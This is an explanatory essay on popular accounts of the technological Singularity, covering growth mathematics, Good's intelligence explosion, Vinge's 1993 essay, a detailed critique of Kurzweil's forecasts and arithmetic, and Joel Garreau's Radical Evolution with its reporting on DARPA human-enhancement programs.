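# Popular accounts of the Singularity: Ray Kurzweil, Joel Garreau and their critics

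## What did "the Singularity" mean before the popular books?

The Singularity is a predicted time when technology, above all machine intelligence, will change human life so fast that earlier experience is no guide to it. For decades the idea circulated mainly among mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers. Two books brought it to a general audience in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computers would improve exponentially, bringing human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. In *Radical Evolution*, the Washington Post reporter Joel Garreau described three futures that accelerating technology might bring: one in which something grander replaces humanity, one of catastrophe, and one in which people steer an uneven course by their own choices.

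By then the word already had several meanings, and they do not all fit together. Part of the trouble is mathematical.

### Three kinds of growth

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The simplest case is a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date, and most kinds of growth never do this. Suppose three quantities all start at 1:

- An exponential quantity grows by a constant percentage, so it doubles in equal periods. Let this one double every five years, which is about 15 percent a year.
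- A logistic quantity follows an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential, slows after its midpoint and levels off. Let this one level off at 9.
- A hyperbolic quantity follows a formula such as 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T a fixed date. Let this one be 10/(10 − t), with t in years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
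| 9 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | infinite |
| 15 | 8 | 4.5 | – |
| 20 | 16 | 6 | – |
| 30 | 64 | 8 | – |

At year 5 an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the two quantities apart. By year 10 the hyperbolic quantity has no finite value. Its percentage growth rate rises with its size (10 percent a year at size 1, 20 percent at size 2), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and infinitely many fit inside ten years. The exponential quantity passes a million at year 100 and remains finite at every later date.

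Exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx, but if the right-hand side becomes kx^(1+e), the solution reaches infinity at a finite date for any e above zero, however small. Sandberg (2009) similarly concluded from his review of the field, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, though. Singularity Hypothesis' *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists nine meanings of the word, including infinite progress in finite time, with the remark that few, if any, find it plausible.

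An inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. The logistic curve in the table has one at year 15, halfway to its ceiling. Its five-year gains are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 before that year, and 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 after it. A pure exponential has no inflection point because it bends upward everywhere. Any stretch of it looks like any other once the axes are rescaled, so the "knee" that readers see on a chart comes from the choice of scale. Popular writers use "inflection point" for a turning point in history, often one where change speeds up, but on a logistic curve it is where growth starts to slow.

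The most important curve in this literature is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. That is a 32-fold gain in ten years and about a 1,000-fold gain in twenty. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, however long it continues. Predicting a break in history from Moore's law therefore requires a further argument.

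### From von Neumann to Good

The first known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

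The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of one undated conversation, though later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own. It comes in a paragraph about whether future generations will still value mathematics. Ulam had told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that his first draft was "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes, in a letter that survives in the Institute for Advanced Study's file *Ulam Obituary* (1957). The meaning of the phrase is also uncertain. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. This is wilder than the behavior of 1/(T − t), which grows without bound as t approaches T. Perhaps von Neumann meant the term in this sense, or perhaps Ulam just used a familiar one.

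Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, attributes the crisis to technology accelerating on a planet that had become too small and too badly organised to absorb the shocks. Superhuman machines were not part of the crisis he described.

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, also saw the acceleration but expected calm to follow. In *The Step to Man* (1965), he argued that many exponential trends were already bending into S-curves. One of his examples was travel. In about a century the top speed had risen from a steam locomotive's 60 or 70 miles an hour to the 17,000 of a spacecraft in orbit, and going faster would change little on Earth. He thought his own generation might be living through the fastest change in human history, "either past or to come". His view of travel looks right so far, since airliners still fly at about the speed they did in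 1965. He also found it hard to see how better computers could change daily life as much as the existing ones had, and that judgement now looks wrong. His picture survived as a rival definition of the Singularity. According to Singularity Hypothesis, the forecaster Theodore Modis holds that it is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration.

The idea that machines would drive the change has a separate origin. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could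 design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Whether it led to Utopia or to extermination would, he wrote, depend on how the machines handled the problem.

The version most often cited is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to the author's note, which flyingpenguin reproduces with the central passage in *Good 1964*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

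Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the gains compound without limit. But if each gain is half the one before, so 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, the machines level off about 21 percent above where they started, without an intelligence explosion. In the famous passage, Good gives no reason to expect the first pattern over the second. Which one occurs depends on how quickly the design problems get harder compared with how quickly the designers get better, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle that.

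Good saw both promise and danger in an ultraintelligent machine. He opens his paper by asserting that human survival depends on building one early. He calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he used the word "Singularity" for the result of Good's mechanism and predicted when it would happen. He claimed that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.

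Vinge starts with four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Interfaces might tie people so closely to computers that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was much easier than building a mind from nothing, and he thought a PhD with a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

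Vinge based his date on hardware. The first three routes depend largely on better computers, and computers had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, so he expected success within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave a specific range. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

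Vinge's range was uncertain. He reports that researchers at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about the brain's raw computing power. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of it. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, which is close to Vinge's own range. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At a doubling every two years, a factor of 1,000 takes about 20 years and a factor of ten billion about 66. So even if the doubling stayed steady, the date could be off by nearly half a century. Vinge also expected the software to be hard and to arrive only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, which would push the date later still.

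Vinge then argues that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, progress will speed up and will include the creation of still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale". He calls this an exponential runaway, but a quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Steps that keep getting shorter are characteristic of hyperbolic growth.

The comparison with human origins is meant to show how large the change would be. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can test ideas against a model of the world in their heads, without suffering the consequences of each mistake, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would bring a similar jump in speed, and the new era would differ from the human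 past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

The analogy is good, and Vinge offers it only as the best he can see, but it rests on a single precedent. The rise of humans shows that a new way of solving problems can transform the planet, but not that another such step is available or would come quickly. The analogy also treats thinking faster and thinking better as the same thing, though Vinge distinguishes them later in the same essay. He calls a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and doubts that it is the interesting case. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

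From this he concludes that we cannot predict what lies past the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He uses the word for this breakdown of the old rules, not for anything infinite. In his view, science-fiction writers had felt this first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. He still writes a good deal about what comes after, including minds that merge and copy parts of themselves, and the possible extinction of the human race.

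Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity never came, which is unusual in this literature. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people assumed, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right that machines cannot think, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever become aware. But if the Singularity was possible at all, he thought no law could stop it, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it first.

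### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the theory of machine intelligence at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two years after Kurzweil's and Garreau's books, he separated the meanings of "the Singularity" into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky 2007).

He puts Kurzweil in the *accelerating change* school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so more change is coming than the recent past suggests. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict when particular inventions will arrive.

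The *event horizon* is Vinge's school. Minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction; in the strong form, they would make it absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky's illustration is the chess computer Deep Blue: anyone who could say where it would move could play at its level. (That may prove less than it seems to. A spectator who has no idea of the next move can still bet sensibly on who will win.)

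Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core idea is a feedback loop in which smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives. Good did not address this condition when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

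The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world of 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress keeps its old pace once AI does the designing, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, but that is true only of the sense involving superhuman minds. Ulam had used the word in print 35 years before Vinge's 1993 essay. Individual writers also do not fit neatly into one school. Vinge takes his date from a hardware trend, his mechanism from Good, and only his conclusion from the event horizon. Evidence against one of these parts does not necessarily refute the others. If the chip industry had stalled in 2005, his dates would have been wrong, but that would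 not have shown that a superhuman mind, whenever it came, would be any easier to foresee.

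## How does Kurzweil argue from faster computers to a break in history?

Vinge said little about how to get from faster hardware to Good's intelligence explosion. Ray Kurzweil spent several books on that gap.

Kurzweil began plotting technology trends in the 1970s because he had concluded that most inventions fail from bad timing, so an inventor needs to know what the world will look like when the product is ready. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He stopped there because he found it hard to see any further. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life after that point and proposed his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies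 tools for the next. He put the law into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay that first circulated as the summary of a forthcoming book. That book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), contains the fullest version of the argument.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change will be so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". A LessWrong review, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, calls this vaguer than earlier uses of the term, which referred to the arrival of machine superintelligence. Kurzweil writes that the change will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves, and that growth rates will stay finite. His Singularity is therefore not one in the mathematical sense, and his argument for a break in history has to rest on the size of the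 change.

### The argument in eight steps

1. The history of the universe is a series of epochs, each with a new way of storing and processing information: first in atoms, then in DNA, in brains and in technology. In a fifth epoch human intelligence merges with technology, and in a sixth intelligence spreads through the universe. (Interpretation for the first four epochs, prediction for the last two.)
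2. Each stage supplies the tools for building the next, so evolution speeds up exponentially. (Assumption. Kurzweil supports it with charts of milestones, which somebody had to select.)
3. The computing power that a dollar buys grew exponentially throughout the twentieth century, across five different technologies. (Data.)
4. When chips reach their limits a sixth technology will take over, and growth will continue through the twenty-first century. (Extrapolation.)
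5. The human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and $1,000 will buy that much computing around 2023. (An estimate for the brain, an extrapolation for the computer.)
6. Ever finer scans will show engineers how the brain works, and they will have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. (Extrapolation for the scanners, assumption that understanding keeps up with them.)
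7. By 2029 computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the machine's conversation from a person's. They will then overtake people, because they are faster, forget nothing and can copy skills from one another. (This follows from steps 5 and 6 only with the further assumption that these advantages decide the matter.)
8. Machines will redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, people will merge with them, and the Singularity will arrive in 2045. (Extrapolation, with a threshold that Kurzweil chose.)

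Only step 3 is data in the ordinary sense. The rest of the chain depends on how far that one trend can carry it.

### The feedback loop

Computer design is Kurzweil's best example of step 2. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Edge published his entry in *What's Your Law?*, they were using workstations that automatically calculated many details of the next generation's design.

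Kurzweil's essay models the growth of computing with two quantities: V, the computing power that a dollar buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers are better research tools. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, so both quantities grow exponentially.

The result depends on W entering that equation to exactly the first power. If dW/dt = kW^p, any p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, and any p below 1 gives growth slower than exponential. With p = 0.9, for example, knowledge eventually grows only like the tenth power of time, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, which would put p above 1. But in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* he rejects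 the infinite solutions, since matter and energy are apparently finite and the data fit slower growth. The growing difficulty of design problems, which Good passed over, pushes p below 1. The model therefore predicts exponential growth only if these effects happen to balance, and the only evidence that they do is the historical record in step 3.

In the model, knowledge also grows in proportion to computing power alone, with no contribution from people, though in 1950 engineers with slide rules were doing nearly all of the work. The model is a better description of a future in which computers do the research than of the century Kurzweil fits it to.

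He then adds a second source of acceleration, which is that people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. The industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of revenue a year by 2005. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. This is faster than any ordinary exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, does not reach infinity at any finite time. The mathematics is right, but spending on computers cannot outgrow the world economy forever, so this second source of acceleration must weaken once computing's share of the economy stops rising.

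### Five kinds of computer

For step 3, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upward. The speed that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

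The strongest part of Kurzweil's argument is his observation that Moore's law is a late stretch of a much longer trend, which ran through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before the integrated circuit. Each of these technologies followed a logistic curve, and when one levelled off another took over. The objection that exponential growth never lasts therefore doesn't refute his argument, since he agrees that it ends for each single technology. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest.

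Whether a series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth depends on how much each one improves performance. If each technology improves performance a thousandfold before it levels off, and a new one arrives every twenty years, performance doubles about every two years. But if the first technology gives a thousandfold gain, the second a hundredfold and the third only tenfold, the series forms a bigger S-curve. Kurzweil's evidence that the gains will not shrink consists of four past transitions between technologies and a list of candidates for the next one: three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing.

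Four handovers from one technology to the next are not many, and Kurzweil admits a case where no successor came. In the 2005 book he writes that transportation has reached a plateau at the top of an S-curve. He says this is because better communication now meets many of the needs that travel used to meet, which may be true. But someone in 1960 who had watched horses give way to trains, trains to propeller aircraft, propellers to jets and jets to rockets would also have counted four handovers, and would have been wrong to expect a fifth.

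Other information technologies support his argument better. Kurzweil says that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and that many doubted anyone could finish in fifteen years. If output doubles every year from that start, the running total passes 100 percent in the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

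### What a brain costs

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. In his 2005 book he used 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail. A note in that book gives 10^15, which is one ten-thousandth of the highest figure.

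He argues that errors of this size hardly matter, which is true for the brain. His 2001 formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), which gives 2.5 billion for 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months by 2049. The table compares the dates from this formula with those from two slower versions that start from the same point in 2000.

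| What $1,000 buys | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling time fixed at 1.2 years | Doubling time of 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One brain at 10^15 | 2020 | 2022 | 2037 |
| One brain at 10^16 | 2023 | 2026 | 2044 |
| One brain at 10^19 | 2032 | 2038 | 2064 |
| Ten billion brains at 10^16 | 2049 | 2066 | 2110 |

In the first column, estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of ten thousand move the date by only twelve years. Doubling every two years instead of about every year has a larger effect, delaying the $1,000 brain by two decades and the date in the bottom row by six decades. So Kurzweil's argument can survive a large error about the brain, but it depends on the growth rate continuing to rise for half a century after his data end.

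The projection also assumes that a simplified kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, is at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. Kurzweil counts this simplified kind from 2000 onward. He estimates that doing so brings his projected dates about six years earlier.

### From a fast computer to the Singularity

Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expects the software to come mainly from studying the brain. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all the regions within two decades. Some neuroscientists deny that better images bring understanding that quickly. Separately, AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that Kurzweil calls software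 progress fast without measuring it in years or comparing it with hardware progress. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

In 2001 Kurzweil also suggested that engineers might train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and then have them read "all of the world's literature". He ranked this below copying the brain, which he called the most compelling scenario. The language models of the 2020s came much closer to the language route than to brain copying. This counts against step 6 as he wrote it, but it helps his conclusion, since human-level software may not depend on brain scanning.

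*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...". He thinks that a machine at this level will "necessarily soar past it", because it would combine human pattern recognition with what computers already do better. Electronic signals travel at least three million times faster than those in the brain, and a skill that one machine learns can pass to all the others. AI Impacts objects that a machine could have some advantages over humans without being better overall. It could think quickly and remember everything but still have poor judgement. This objection is weaker if "human level" means everything that any human can do, because such a machine would have no weak spots for its speed to make up for. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether machines will reach that level, and less about what happens afterwards.

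To show how much faster progress could become, Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's. He says an hour of their work would bring a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the figure includes their speed but not their greater intelligence. The calculation also assumes that research consists only of thinking. Faster scientists would still have to wait just as long for a clinical trial or a harvest, unless simulation could replace it.

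In step 8, Kurzweil predicts that nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect neurons to machine intelligence. Biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity, while the capacity of the machine part at least doubles every year. After ten years the machine part would be a thousand times larger, and after twenty a million times. He insists that the result will still be human civilization because, in his account, people gradually become mostly machine rather than being replaced by machines.

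He set the date at 2045 because nonbiological intelligence would by then be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* has the ingredients for this sum. Around 2049, $1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Multiply the two, and one year's purchases equal a billion times the human race. (The same formula gives only about 24 million times for 2045, so the chapter and the appendix are a few years apart.)

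Kurzweil set the threshold at a billion human races, which gives the date 2045, because he judged that this much computing was enough to call the Singularity. With spending fixed at a trillion dollars, a threshold of one thousand human races would put the Singularity in 2034, a million would put it in 2042, and a trillion in 2055. The curve has no special feature at any of these dates. His method is a reasonable way to date a gradual change, but it does not show that there will be a break. To show that, he also needs the claim that a large enough amount of computing transforms everything else, which does not follow from the formula for computing.

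In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger, although AI had developed over the previous nineteen years in ways he had not given priority. His emphasis did change. The subtitle of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was "When Humans Transcend Biology", and the new one is "When We Merge with AI". He also devotes a chapter to evidence that nearly every aspect of human life has improved over the centuries, which is more an argument for welcoming the Singularity than for expecting it.

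### How much progress fits into a century?

Kurzweil also describes the size of the change without relying on computers. He claims that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, is doubling every decade, and he derives his most famous numbers from this claim. At the rate of progress in 2000, he writes, everything achieved in the twentieth century would have taken about twenty years. The next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The twenty-first century would see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth.

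These figures are easy to check. If the rate of progress doubles every d years, then t years ago it was 2^(−t/d) times today's rate. The last T years add up to (d/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−T/d)) years of progress at today's rate, where ln 2 is about 0.693, and the next T years add up to (d/ln 2)(2^(T/d) − 1). The table's second-to-last column uses a cruder method, which applies the rate reached in each decade's final year to the whole decade.

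| | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling every 14 years | Every 10 years, in steps | Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twentieth century, in years at the 2000 rate | 14.4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Twenty-first century, same unit | 14,800 | 2,800 | 20,460 | 20,000 |
| Ratio of the two centuries | 1,024 | 141 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Time for the next 20 years' worth | 12.5 years | 13.9 years | 10 years | 14 years |
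| Time for the 20 after that | 6.6 years | 8.2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Time for the next 100 years' worth | 30 years | 36 years | 25 years | 25 years |

No single doubling time on a smooth curve gives both 20 and 20,000. A doubling time of 14 years fits the past century and the next fourteen years, but gives only a seventh of the progress Kurzweil claims for the twenty-first century. To reach 20,000, the doubling time over this century must average about nine and a half years. Kurzweil could reply that doubling times shrink, and in 2001 he said that the acceleration was itself accelerating. But the step method is a simpler explanation, because a doubling every decade yields his 20, his 20,000, his thousandfold ratio and his claim about a century of progress in 25 years. Only the 14 and the 7 do not fit. If that is how he worked, he overstated the progress of both centuries by 39 percent,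 which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Kurzweil's figures also vary between texts. In 2001 he equated the twentieth century's progress with 25 years at the rate of 2000, instead of 20, and the larger number remains in an essay he reissued in *celebrating* (2020), a selection for the book's fifteenth anniversary. On a smooth curve, 25 years implies that the rate of progress doubles in nearly 18 years and that the twenty-first century will bring about 1,250 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

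Michael Bess extends the sequence of 20, 14 and 7 years in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, and finds that it "quickly veers into the absurd". If each block of progress took half as long as the one before, the blocks from the 14-year one onward would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But that is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. When the rate doubles every decade, the blocks take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Bess's objection shows that the sequence is a careless way to present the idea, but it does not refute the exponential claim.

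A more serious problem is the unit of progress. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, takes progress to mean something like the advance of human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and concludes that the claim of 20,000 years "must be wildly wrong". Running the formula backwards shows why someone might think so. With a doubling every decade, everything that happened between 1900 and 1910, including the first powered flight, special relativity and the chemistry behind synthetic fertilizer, amounts to about five days of progress at the rate of 2000. Even with a doubling time of 14 years, it comes to only about a month. A thousandfold speed-up in a century is very hard to believe of knowledge or welfare, though it is unremarkable for calculations per dollar.

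Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by the time between major innovations, and even by this measure a doubling time of a decade is recent. In his 2001 essay he says that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. Going from 150 years to three is a fiftyfold speed-up, or fewer than six doublings in a thousand years, while doubling every decade would have produced a hundred. His long-run history is therefore consistent with his numbers for this century only if the doubling time has shrunk enormously, and his forecast depends on how the doubling time changes from here.

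By the same arithmetic, if the rate of progress doubles every d years, all the progress in history adds up to d/ln 2 years at today's rate, and the next d years will supply that much again. However far back someone looks, the past can therefore never be a guide to more than the next d years, a consequence that popular versions tend to miss. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, says the next 100 years will bring as much change as the last 20,000. This is far weaker than claiming 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. With the doubling every ten years that the summary also mentions, the next ten years alone would match the last 20,000.

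Joel Garreau gives a similar rule in *Radical Evolution*, that the last 20 years are a guide to the next 8 and the last 50 to the next 14. The first pair implies that the rate of progress doubles about every 10 years. At that pace the last 50 years match just under the next 10, and no stretch of the past, however long, could match the next 14. The second pair requires a doubling time of about 15 years, and the last 20 years would then match the next 10, which is the version in the Long Now summary. Over a century, the rate of progress grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every 10 years, but only about a hundredfold if it doubles every 15.

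## What did Joel Garreau's Radical Evolution say would happen?

Joel Garreau was a newspaper reporter who, by his own account, did not care much about gadgets. In *Radical Evolution* he asked what people might do once technology could alter their minds and bodies. He collected several answers and said he could not predict the future, whereas Kurzweil, an inventor, was defending a forecast in *The Singularity Is Near*.

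Garreau wanted readers who would never pick up a book about computers. In the prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he describes sitting outside a San Francisco laundry and wondering how to explain engineered humans to someone like the woman who ran it. He decided to write about people. He reported from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, and he wrote long profiles of inventors and their critics. To arrange what they told him he used scenario planning, in which the planner writes several consistent stories about the future to bring out the assumptions behind each one. (He belonged to the Global Business Network, an organization of scenario planners, according to *New Stuff*, the book's page on his website.)

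### From changing the world to changing people

"We are at an inflection point in history," Garreau writes. For thousands of years, he argues, people aimed their technology outward, at their surroundings. Fire and clothes kept out the cold, farming secured food, and telephones and airplanes shortened distances. Now engineers have begun to aim it inward, at minds, memories, metabolisms, personalities and children. He expects this to alter what being human means more than anything has for tens of thousands of years. (By "inflection point" he means a turning point, not the mathematical kind.)

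The tens of thousands of years refer to the time since more than one kind of human last lived on Earth, which Garreau puts at about 25,000 or 50,000 years ago, depending on which fossils count as a different kind. So his claim holds only if enhanced people will differ from everyone else roughly as much as Neanderthals differed from modern humans. A better memory or an extra fifty years of life would not obviously make them that different.

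The line between outward and inward is also blurry. Garreau puts antibiotics on the outward side because they hold off microbes, though they work inside the body. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier points out later in the book that people learned to read and write with the same brains their illiterate ancestors had. If writing changed minds that much, inward technology is about five thousand years old. Changing the body's inherited equipment directly, by editing genes or wiring neurons to computers, would be new. This narrower claim is easier to defend. Garreau became more cautious. In a talk to the US Army he spoke of "one of the biggest inflection points in the past 10,000 years", as Bassett (2016) reports in *Former journalist who embedded with DARPA delivers 'Radical Evolution' seminar*.

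Vinge had compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, but he expected superhuman minds, most likely machines, to cause it. Garreau described a change in people themselves. It could happen even if no machine ever matched a human mind, and it would leave people with choices to make.

Garreau wondered why the news in the late 1990s was mostly about peace, prosperity and a White House sex scandal when people around him were arguing about whether the new technology was the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire. He concluded that culture lags behind invention. The 1950s brought television, mainframe computers and nuclear missiles but stayed quiet, and the upheaval came in the 1960s. Likewise, the frivolous 1920s, with their cars, radios and telephones, were followed by the turbulent 1930s. By this pattern, a cultural revolution was due early in the new century.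 Two pairs of decades are weak evidence, though, and the Depression had much more to do with the turbulence of the 1930s than new technology did.

### The Curve

The Curve is Garreau's name for simultaneous exponential change in genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, which he shortens to GRIN. He expects information technology, which sets the pace, to double in power every 18 months, a hundredfold gain in ten years. Curtis Thompson, a professor of religion who reviewed the book, quotes him as expecting this to continue "for as far as the eye can see" (Thompson (2007), in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*).

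Garreau expects the other three fields to speed up as well, because all four combine and advance one another. His argument depends heavily on this step, since his subject is bodies rather than chips. He supports it with milestones in *Be All You Can Be*, his chapter on DARPA. He says that in 1985 people thought the human genome would not be decoded until 2010 or 2020, but scientists decoded it in 2001 at a fraction of the estimated cost. Cloned mice, cats and pigs followed the first cloned sheep.

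These examples show that biology was moving quickly, but they don't establish a doubling time. Reading a genome is much easier than safely rewriting one in a living person, and faster chips don't shorten clinical trials.

### What DARPA was paying for

The DARPA chapter begins with Gina Goldblatt, a college student with cerebral palsy who uses a wheelchair. Her father, Michael Goldblatt, ran the agency's Defense Sciences Office. He told Garreau that she was his inspiration and that the research he was funding might one day let her walk.

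He liked to talk about an experiment with an owl monkey named Belle, who had learned to move a joystick left or right to match a light, for a drop of fruit juice. Researchers at Duke University placed probes thinner than sewing thread beside single neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movements. They sent the signals to two computers, one in the next room and one 600 miles away at MIT, each controlling a robot arm. Then they disconnected the joystick. In Garreau's account, Belle kept playing by thought alone, and both robot arms moved as her own arm would have. He calls her telekinetic, which makes the result sound stranger than it is, since wires and an internet connection carried the signals.

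Other program managers wanted soldiers who could do without ordinary human needs. Joe Bielitzki, who ran the Metabolically Dominant Soldier program, said that special forces working around the clock would burn about 12,000 calories a day, more than they could carry or comfortably eat. He wanted to alter their muscle cells so they could live off stored fat for three to five days. He also expected to enable someone who had trained hard enough to do 80 pull-ups to do 300. He would consider his work a success if the International Olympic Committee banned everything he produced.

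Garreau asks whether all these projects will work and answers, "Unquestionably, no." DARPA wants projects that other funders consider too risky. It funded the Arpanet, which grew into the internet, but also Cold War research on extrasensory perception. A tour of the agency therefore shows what engineers are attempting but is a poor guide to what will exist in fifteen years. Garreau lists dozens of past successes but doesn't give the number of failures, so a reader can't work out the odds for the next project.

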